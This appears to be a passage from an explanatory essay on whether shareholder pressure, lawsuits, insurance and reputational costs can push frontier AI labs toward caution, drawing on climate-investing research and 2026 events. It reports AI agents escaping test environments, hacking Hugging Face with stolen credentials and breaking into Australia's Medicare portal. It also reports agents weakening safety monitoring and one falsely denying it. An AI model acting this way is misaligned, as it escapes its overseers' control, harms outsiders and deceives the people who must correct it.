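Ormazabal and colleagues found that among companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in developed countries, larger stakes held by the three managers went with lower emissions. In their most cautious estimate, a rise of 2.1 percentage points in the managers' combined stake went with about 2% lower emissions. The relationship appeared only once the managers owned more than about 3% or 4% of a company, and it grew stronger in later years, as they began to talk more about climate. The study found no such relationship among companies outside the index.

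In the year to June 2019, BlackRock held calls or meetings with 1,458 companies, about 9% of those it held shares in. High emitters were more likely to get one. All this is what one would expect if the managers were using their influence.

The same pattern might appear even if the asset managers didn't cause it. Their stakes grew during the same years in which governments tightened climate rules and renewable power became cheaper. The researchers compared each company with itself over time and allowed for trends in each country and industry, which rules out many such explanations, but not all. For example, a company might cut emissions because of pressure from its customers, which the data don't capture. A company can also cut its own emissions by selling a coal plant that the buyer keeps running. Where a company did not publish its emissions, the data provider estimated them with a model.

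Their best answer to the problem uses two American share indexes, the Russell 1000, which contains the 1,000 largest companies, and the Russell 2000, which contains the next 2,000. The companies ranked 1,000th and 1,001st are very similar, but index funds tend to own more of the 1,001st because it is among the biggest in its index rather than the smallest. Chance therefore affects how much the three managers own. Companies in which the three managers' stakes rose for this reason later had lower emissions.

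This makes real influence more plausible, at least at companies near the cutoff, which are much smaller than Exxon. But Hastreiter used a different measure of emissions and found no effect from the coalition's combined stake. Even if the 2% is entirely causal, it results from one sizeable increase in ownership, which investors can't repeat every year. According to a United Nations study cited by Ormazabal and colleagues, world emissions needed to fall by about 5% each year to limit warming to 1.5°C.

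### Selling instead of voting

Some investors sold their fossil fuel shares, hoping to raise the companies' cost of capital, which is the return investors demand for providing money. In theory, the buyers end up holding more of the shares than they would like, so they demand a higher return for the extra risk.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much divestment raises a company's cost of capital. The effect depends on how much of the world's wealth the sellers own, how much of the market the unwanted companies make up, and how closely those companies' shares move with the rest of the market. Most shares rise and fall together, so other investors take little extra risk by buying the unwanted ones and require only slightly higher returns. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that divestment on its current scale is far too small to change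 companies' investment decisions. The sellers would need to own more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

If divestment did make capital more expensive for polluters, it might do harm. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue studied how American companies responded when capital became cheaper or more expensive. Companies that already polluted little barely changed. Heavy polluters became dirtier when capital became more expensive, probably because a cleaner plant costs a lot now and pays off later, while an old one brings in cash immediately. Ng, Wang and Yu (2023) similarly found that companies short of finance were less likely to decarbonise, using data from 51 countries.

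An invented example shows why the polluters matter so much more. Suppose an insurer emits 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every $1 million of revenue and a cement maker emits 1,000. If cheap capital helped the insurer eliminate its emissions, that would save 4 tonnes per $1 million of revenue, but if expensive capital led the cement maker to emit 1% more per $1 million, that would add 10 tonnes.

Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling shares with voting them in a mathematical model, *Exit versus Voice* (2022). The shareholders in the model care mostly about their own money but give a small weight to other people's losses. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a cleaner process that prevents $150 million of harm to others. A saver who owns one millionth of the company would pay $100 of that cost, while everyone else would be about $50 million better off overall.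 If she values a dollar for other people at even 1% of a dollar for herself, that benefit is worth $500,000 to her, so she votes for the cleaner process.

If she sells her shares instead, somebody who cares less can buy them. The company then switches only if sellers push its share price down by more than the switch would cost. In the model, voting produces the best result for society as long as most shareholders are well diversified and care at least slightly about others, while selling does so only if people care a great deal.

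The model assumes that savers vote, and that each one votes as if her vote could decide the result. In practice, fund managers cast most of the votes, and the law mostly requires them to seek returns. The model is therefore more convincing as an argument for letting savers vote than as a prediction of how a fund manager like BlackRock will vote.

### The retreat from climate stewardship

In February 2024 State Street and JPMorgan's asset management arm left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. State Street objected that the coalition's new requirements conflicted with its independence. The requirements were part of a change of strategy in which the coalition began to press for actual cuts in emissions.

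Members of the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative had promised to work towards net zero emissions across their investments by 2050. Vanguard left in December 2022 and BlackRock in January 2025. The initiative suspended its activities a few days after BlackRock left.

Membership had put companies at risk of losing business for political reasons. A 2021 Texas law barred state bodies from doing business with companies that shunned fossil fuels, and the state kept BlackRock on its blacklist until 2025. In *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*, Bernd (2026) describes how the company won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them.

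#### The antitrust case

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over their stakes in eight publicly traded coal companies (Farah 2026, *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard*). The states allege that the managers used their shares to make rival coal producers cut output, which raised prices. They cite the managers' membership of the climate coalitions as evidence of an agreement. The managers replied that the states had not given one example of a manager telling a coal company to produce less (Fidelity, *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*).

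In August 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, American law exempts purely passive investors from one of the antitrust rules in question, but the judge held that the managers did not qualify at this stage, partly because they had joined the coalitions and voted against coal companies' directors. The ruling did not decide whether the managers broke the law because, as ESG Dive noted, the judge had to assume that the states' allegations were true.

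Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied doing anything unlawful. For five years, its American funds may not urge any company to reduce carbon emissions or threaten to sell shares to make a company do something. The ban on threats covers every company they hold shares in, so it would also apply to an AI developer. Vanguard must vote and engage only to get the best long-term returns for investors in each fund. This rule might still let a whole-market fund favour caution at an AI lab, if Vanguard believed that caution would increase that fund's returns.

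BlackRock and State Street were still fighting the case in spring 2026. They asked the judge to throw out claims based on people who had bought electricity, not coal, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. The states answered in April that only Iowa and Nebraska wanted damages for these indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). Texas may not lead the case for much longer. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, is leaving office, and his successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026).

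#### Exxon sues its shareholders

In January 2024 Exxon also sued Arjuna Capital, a small American investment firm, and Follow This, a Dutch shareholder group, to keep their proposal for faster emissions cuts off its ballot. They withdrew the proposal within two weeks, but Exxon continued the case. The judge dismissed the claim against Follow This because the court had no jurisdiction over it. Arjuna then promised never to submit such a proposal to Exxon again, and in June the judge ended the case because there was nothing left to decide.

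CalPERS, California's large public pension fund, voted against all of Exxon's directors in protest, but the directors won easily. Only three years earlier, Exxon's shareholders had replaced a quarter of the board.

#### The votes of 2025 and 2026

American companies received 182 environmental proposals from shareholders in 2024, 138 in 2025 and 97 in 2026, according to Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, in *The 2026 Proxy Season*. None won a majority in 2025 or in the 2026 votes counted for the paper. New guidance from the American regulator had made large passive investors more careful about what they said to companies.

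The lawsuits can't explain the whole decline. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* reports that average support for environmental and social proposals has fallen every year since 2022, and Texas didn't sue until 2024. Mishra gives several reasons, including more prescriptive proposals, better disclosure by large companies and fear of a political backlash. Proposals from opponents of climate and diversity policies also pull the average down, because they got only about 1.6% support. Support for climate proposals rose from 12.1% in 2025 to 18.2% in the first half of 2026, though there were fewer of them.

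Some activists lost faith in the method. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that pressed banks and large emitters to keep their net zero promises, closed in May 2026. The group wrote in a report that its approach "only works at the margins" without stronger laws (quoted in Raimonde, 2026, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*).

### What carries over to AI

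There are only a handful of frontier labs, so investors could study each one closely, whereas Climate Action 100+ had to divide its attention among 169 companies by 2025. But outside shareholders have much less power at the leading labs than they had at Exxon, where the campaign worked because each share carried one vote and no single owner controlled the result. At Meta, an activist with 0.02% of the shares could persuade every index fund and still be outvoted by Mark Zuckerberg.

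Engine No. 1 could also point to Exxon's poor returns, so its supporters did not have to choose between the climate and their money. Shareholders of a successful AI company have no such grievance, and a campaign to delay its best product would require them to give up profits. They might be more willing to support such a campaign after an accident or a crash in the share price.

Harm is much harder to measure for AI than for carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, and analysts can estimate a company's emissions even if it publishes nothing. Even with those estimates, researchers still disagree about whether investors reduced emissions. AI has no comparable unit for the risk that a new model will help someone make a weapon or will escape its developer's control. An investor can check whether a lab has published a safety policy, but that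 is closer to checking whether a company has set a 2050 emissions target than to measuring its emissions. A lab can sincerely promise to stop if a future model proves too dangerous, but the promise doesn't require it to change anything until such a model exists.

Climate engagement was also slow. Hastreiter detected no emissions cut from five years of it. A shareholder who loses a vote at an AI company usually waits a year for the next annual meeting, and the company may release several models before then.

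The antitrust problem may be worse for AI than for coal. Rivals can undo the benefit of one lab's delay, so a universal owner would want all the labs to slow down together. But investors who jointly asked competing labs to release fewer products, or to release them later, would be doing something similar to what Texas accuses the asset managers of doing with coal producers. They would face less antitrust risk if each investor separately asked for better testing, or if they supported a law that applied to every lab.

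Withholding money could affect AI labs more than oil companies. Exxon made $56 billion in 2022 and could pay for its wells without selling new shares, so the investors who shunned it didn't leave it short of money. OpenAI and Anthropic still rely on outside funding. Hartzmark and Shue studied pollution, not AI, but their findings suggest that a lab short of money might cut safety research that earns nothing this year and release its next model sooner.

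## Can the threat of lawsuits make investors demand caution?

If criminals attacked a hospital with help from a lab's model, and the hospital could sue the lab and win, the lab's shareholders would bear the cost of the damage. Lawsuits could therefore give investors a financial reason to want fewer accidents, even if the lab is their only investment.

Much of the cost of an injury caused by an AI lab may never reach the lab's shareholders. The victim has to connect the injury to the lab, sue, and win damages or a settlement. An insurer may pay part of that money. The rest lowers the value of the company, and shareholders who notice the loss may press the executives to take more care.

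Ordinary damages won't worry the owners of a very large lab unless one ruling opens the way to a great many claims, or a court stops the lab from selling a product. In an invented example, a model causes $100 million of harm. There is a 50% chance that the victims sue and, if they do, a 40% chance that they win the full amount, so the expected payment is $20 million, of which insurance covers $15 million. If the lab is worth $1 trillion, someone who owns $1,000 of its shares expects to lose half a cent from one such accident and $5 from a thousand.

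| Kind of lawsuit | Who sues | What they must show | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury claim | People harmed | A careless act or a defective product caused the harm | The victims |
| Government action | Usually a state's attorney general | The company broke a law, such as a ban on deceiving consumers | The state, and sometimes consumers |
| Securities suit | People who bought shares | The company misled them about something important | Those buyers |
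| Derivative suit | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | The directors failed in their duties to the company | The company |

### Claims by people harmed

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death. By December 2026 a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most include claims of negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability.

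Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for the harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. OpenAI argues that this rule doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service. The families answer that ChatGPT is defective because OpenAI designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If the families win this argument, later claimants will have much less to prove, which could matter more to investors than the damages in any one case.

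OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, though it was also facing public criticism. Its investors showed less concern. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in 2026, while the Raines' case was still open.

Character.AI, a much smaller company whose users chat with invented characters, also faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle several families' claims. Fortune (2026) reported that they had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

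Character.AI, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It had more than $50 million of debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), but it mainly blamed the cost of developing its technology. The lawsuits were probably only one cause of its failure.

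The timing of Garcia's lawsuit probably weakened any lesson for venture investors. In 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI and rehired its founders. Press reports at the time said the deal bought out the company's early investors. Garcia sued some weeks later. An investor who has already sold can't lose money from a lawsuit, although a buyer who expects one may offer a lower price.

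If a family won $100 million from Character.AI today, the company would have too few assets to pay it. Selling those assets might also do new harm. Forty-two attorneys general objected that the company's asset sale would include private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

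Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is far larger than most injury claims. Authors sued the company for downloading pirated books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. American copyright law sets damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each work and reserves the highest amounts for deliberate infringement. The case covered about 480,000 books, so Anthropic could have owed between $360 million and $72 billion.

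Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book and agreed to destroy the pirated copies. In September 2025, the same month the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval, Anthropic announced $13 billion of new investment at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement was less than 1% of that valuation, and investors evidently thought the company could afford it.

The case shows how a lawsuit can change a company's conduct when the law sets damages for each violation and the claimants can count the violations. Nobody can count the people a dangerous model might hurt next year, so a lab's investors can estimate the cost of pirating another library much more easily than the cost of skipping a safety test.

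### Actions by governments

A government can sue before any one victim has suffered a large loss, and it can ask a judge to change how a company works. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation as well as damages, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it called its products safe when they were harming users, especially children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a separate claim that Iowa added about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

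California's lawsuit relates most closely to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

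Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate protection and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major lab had found the same problem, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

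The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted 10 million Californians who had each read a misleading promise, each defendant would owe $25 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change the risky practices and give up any profits from them. An order that delayed the training of new models could easily cost investors more than a $200,000 fine.

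States can win very large sums. In August 2026 Meta and 51 attorneys general proposed a $17 billion settlement, subject to court approval, over harm from Facebook and Instagram (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). That sum would be about 1.4% of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI still raised its $11 billion in the month that California sued, and there is no good evidence that the lawsuit lowered the price.

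### Securities suits

A company that sells shares must not mislead buyers about important facts. The law is especially strict when the company lists on a stock exchange, because buyers can then sue over a seriously false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Suppose Anthropic had falsely written that it tests every model for a particular danger before release. If the truth came out and the shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion across the 1.127 billion shares in the offering. That gives a company a real incentive to describe its safety work accurately, but it can also protect itself by promising less. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it could not assure them its safeguards would prove adequate, NPR reported, and a buyer who has read that warning will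 find it harder to claim that the company guaranteed safety. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague statements, such as "we take safety seriously".

The best-known securities suits over AI have accused companies of overstating their products. In June 2025, for example, shareholders sued Apple, which doesn't run a leading frontier lab, for allegedly exaggerating how soon it could add advanced AI features to its Siri assistant. A lab that promised a model in March and held it until May for more tests might face a similar claim if its executives had known from the start that March was unrealistic.

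Even a successful suit gives a diversified fund little. The company pays the damages, so its current shareholders are paying people who bought at the inflated price. A fund that bought shares both before and after the false statement is partly paying itself. The lawyers take part of the money, and the people the model harmed get none of it.

### The oversight duty

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to oversee the company. The duty of oversight comes mainly from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after employees made illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. The court approved a settlement and said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them.

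Directors break this oversight duty if they set up no such system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness, and for many years they almost always lost.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled everything it had sold and needed an emergency investment to survive. Its managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. The parties later settled for $60 million. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors.

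OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and safety is arguably as central to their business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. Suppose a lab's testers report three times that an agent has escaped its test environment, and the executives never tell the board. If the directors had no procedure for hearing about such incidents, they would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors were.

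But suppose a safety committee hears all three reports, discusses them and decides to continue. If a disaster follows and shareholders sue, they will probably lose, because courts are reluctant to second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith. The oversight duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to find out about danger, but much less reason to choose the cautious option once they know.

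Courts apply directors' duty of oversight more readily when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a bad business risk. New safety laws could therefore strengthen that duty. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so their directors must now oversee compliance with specific legal obligations.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's stated benefit. In Delaware, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. A pension fund could own enough of Anthropic to sue, but a victim who owns no shares could not sue on this ground.

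Investors can use a derivative suit to force a change in how a company handles risk, as Alphabet's 2025 settlement shows. Pension funds had accused the company's directors of exposing it to penalties by allowing anticompetitive conduct. Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance and to create a board committee to oversee it. However, the case did not concern AI safety, and $50 million a year is about 0.05% of Alphabet's $100 billion profit in 2024.

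### Harm larger than the company

In all these lawsuits, the threat of damages deters a company too little if it is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but limited liability means that the owners can lose only the lab itself, so their expected loss is $10 billion.

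Spending $20 billion to remove the danger would be worthwhile for society but not for the owners. A precaution that only reduced the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would still save $30 billion in expectation, but the owners would pay nothing for it because they would lose everything in a disaster of either size.

The next table repeats the calculation for harms of different sizes, always with a 1% chance and a lab worth $1 trillion. It assumes that courts award the victims full damages. The hurricane and pandemic estimates come from *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025).

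| Size of harm | For comparison | Expected harm | Owners' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement | $15 million | $15 million |
| $125 billion | Hurricane Katrina | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| $5 trillion | Invented example | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| $16 trillion | Cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States | $160 billion | $10 billion |

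Friedman argues that no frontier lab could pay for a large enough catastrophe, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little sign that the major developers are judgment-proof. The two views largely concern different sizes of harm. A lab worth $1 trillion has enough assets to pay for a wrongful-death suit, a copyright claim or even a cyberattack that costs $50 billion, but far too few to pay for an accident that costs as much as the pandemic.

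Even between those extremes, a lab with a high valuation might not be able to compensate victims in full. Most of its value comes from profits that investors expect in future, and a serious accident could destroy those expectations just when victims ask for money. Anthropic has promised its cloud suppliers more money than it raised in November 2026, so to pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, it would probably have to borrow or sell shares when investors were frightened. The owners would still suffer a heavy loss, which is what matters for deterrence.

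### Insurers and their exclusions

Insurers have changed their behaviour more visibly than investors have. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to insurers across the United States in January 2026.

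An exclusion means the insurer won't pay for a certain kind of loss, however much cover the customer has bought. Insurers fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. They can absorb a $400 million loss at one customer more easily than 10,000 smaller losses at once, because they rely on most customers having no claim in a given year.

Labs have had trouble buying enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for future claims. When insurers withdraw, shareholders bear more of the cost of accidents and have more reason to care about them. But the lab also loses an outsider who might have inspected its safety work before selling it a policy.

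Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurance makes a company safer. Insurance can make a company more careless because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by charging risky customers more, making them pay part of each loss, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. Insurance makes a company safer overall only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

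Insurers have a mixed record. Some have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced their policies to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. Trout concludes that insurance could help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the insured company's customers. Customers may leave if a company's chatbot harms them, but they may hardly notice if its agent breaks into another company's servers, as happened to Hugging Face.

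Insurance could also make the risk of a rare disaster visible in a lab's accounts. A policy that covers a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss would have to cost at least $1 billion a year. If better testing halved the chance, the premium could fall by $500 million. Shareholders would see that saving every year, whereas without insurance they might see no benefit from the tests for decades.

Trout thinks this won't happen unless governments make labs buy catastrophe cover, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own together, and forbid each lab to insure itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the research was funded separately. Pricing is a serious obstacle because insurers have no history of frontier AI catastrophes to learn from. If the insurer thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% when it is really 1%, it will charge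 a tenth of the right premium and tell investors that the lab is safe.

### Making labs pay for each other's disasters

Friedman proposes that when a lab can't pay for a catastrophe, the other frontier labs should cover the rest. The proposal follows the American system in which insurers jointly pay the customers of an insurer that fails. Suppose a lab causes $1.5 trillion of harm and can pay only $1 trillion. If the law assigned three rivals 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining $500 billion, they would owe $250 billion, $150 billion and $100 billion.

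A careful lab's shareholders would then have a reason to worry about a careless rival. The labs might share safety tools, agree on common standards and pay for audits of one another. At present, a lab that spends a year on a safety tool pays the whole cost, and its rivals can copy the result.

One objection is that a lab would take more risks if others had to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the lab responsible has run out of money, so its owners still lose everything. Riskier labs would also owe a larger share of the damages from other labs' disasters. But Friedman suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and revenue, none of which measures how carefully a lab tests its models, so a large, careful lab could pay more than a small, reckless one.

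The proposal would not cover every disaster either. If all the labs together could pay $4 trillion, an accident as costly as the pandemic would still leave $12 trillion unpaid. And if courts rarely hold labs liable, as Friedman acknowledges, the labs will have little to fear from sharing the damages.

### The subscribers' antitrust suit

Labs also risk being sued for cooperating on safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

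The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed with each other, because rivals can usually hold the same opinion, and even say so in public, without breaking the law. If the companies lose, American antitrust law triples the damages, and each company can be liable for the whole amount. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $20 each, the tripled damages would be $3 billion.

This changes what caution could cost investors, because labs that delay together keep their customers but may have to pay them damages. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept a genuine safety agreement, but suggests writing an explicit exemption into any law on shared liability.

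## Do safety scandals cost labs funding or value?

A scandal can cost a company more than a fine or a settlement. Customers may leave, employees may quit, and investors may demand a larger stake for the same money. Suppose a lab earns $40 billion a year and a regulator fines it $200 million for a dangerous release. If the lab also loses 5% of its business, its revenue falls by $2 billion in the first year, ten times the fine. If scandals regularly had this effect, investors would have a reason to want caution even where courts award little.

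### Reputation in other industries

Economists usually measure a company's loss of reputation by taking the fall in its market value when the bad news comes out and subtracting the fines, damages and clean-up costs. They treat the remainder as the reputational penalty, meaning the profit that investors expect the company to lose through lower sales and more expensive contracts and finance.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that the US stock market regulator pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times as large, or roughly $176 million, not counting the fall in share value that came from correcting the false accounts. For each dollar of value that a company had falsely added, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents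 in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

For pollution, by contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties, so little of the loss came from damage to their reputations. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with the original data and with newer cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. In the newer cases, legal penalties were higher in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' value.

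The likely reason is that people who do business with a company can punish it, while outsiders mostly can't. If a company deceives its bank, the bank can charge more for the next loan. A family downstream from a chemical plant may never have bought anything from the plant's owner, so the family has no business to take elsewhere. They can sue or complain to a regulator, and then the cost to the company is a legal penalty.

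AI accidents divide in a similar way, but some that harm outsiders also worry customers. If a lab's agent breaks into a stranger's servers, the lab's customers may wonder what it could do on their own networks. OpenAI's accidents of 2026 were of this kind, so one might expect them to hurt its reputation more than a spill would hurt a chemical company's.

### Incidents and valuations

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack in July. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On 20 October it described two recent cases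 in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

The table lists these incidents and some earlier scandals, with each company's last known price before the news and its next known price after it.

| Date | Incident | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, leave the company | $86 billion (staff share sale planned in 2023) | $157 billion (October 2024) |
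| August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI over his death | $300 billion (March 2025) | $500 billion (staff share sale, October 2025) |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of contributing to suicides and delusions | $500 billion | $730 billion before new money, $852 billion with it (March 2026) |
| June to October 2026 | OpenAI's agent incidents, including Medicare and Hugging Face | $852 billion | $1.25 trillion before new money (November 2026) |
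| January 2026 | xAI's chatbot Grok produces sexualised images of real women without their consent | $113 billion (March 2025, including X) | $230 billion (January 2026) |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's death | More than $1 billion (2023) | Bankruptcy, with a $20 million opening bid for its assets (October 2026) |

The $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion that investors had just put in, while the $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money. An investor who bought OpenAI shares in March 2026 had therefore gained about 47% on paper by November, despite the incidents.

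French officials referred images generated by xAI's chatbot, Grok, to prosecutors on 2 January, and Britain's technology secretary called them "appalling and unacceptable", according to IBTimes UK's *xAI Bags $20B As Elon Musk Celebrates a Funding Win*. Fortune (2026) reported that on 6 January xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, although it had sought only $15 billion. But press reports had already mentioned a $230 billion valuation in November, so investors had probably agreed the main terms before the scandal, and the funding round shows only that the scandal didn't make them withdraw.

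The other xAI prices are weaker evidence. The $113 billion comes from *xAI Secures Record $20 Billion Funding Round* and covers the social network X as well as the lab. Sacra, a private-company research firm, cites a Reuters report that SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so that price isn't an independent measure of xAI's value.

Character.AI is the only company in the table that lost nearly all its value. The people allegedly harmed were its own users, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, giving up part of its market. This fits the theory that customers, but not outsiders, can punish a company. However, OpenAI faced similar lawsuits and kept growing. Unlike Character.AI, it had many products to sell besides the one that frightened parents.

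Losing staff may take years to affect a company's value. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and he soon joined Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI, in 2020 and 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. By November 2026 Anthropic was worth more than OpenAI. That may be the greatest reputational harm any lab has suffered, but it would not have affected OpenAI's first funding round after the founders left.

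### Did the agent incidents lower OpenAI's price?

OpenAI did get a lower valuation than it wanted in autumn 2026. In September, investors proposed $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it deserved at least $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). OpenAI then asked for $1.4 trillion, but by 22 October it had come down to $1.25 trillion, about 11% less, because some investors objected to the price (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*).

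Some of those investors may have had the agent incidents in mind, but disappointing revenue is a more obvious explanation. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue on 1 October at nearly $70 billion a year. A week later AI shares fell on a report that the figure was much lower. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* figure of $50 billion a year after deductions. News of the lower valuation came two weeks after the revenue report and two days after OpenAI's disclosure about its monitoring, so we can't separate the two causes by their timing. California's lawsuit came too late to affect the price.

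The incidents may instead have delayed OpenAI's stock market listing. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and said the company first had a lot to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). If safety was the reason, OpenAI's safety problems kept it out of the public market in the year Anthropic raised a record sum there. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that growth had slowed in the first half of the year, which would also be a reason to wait.

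### A better test

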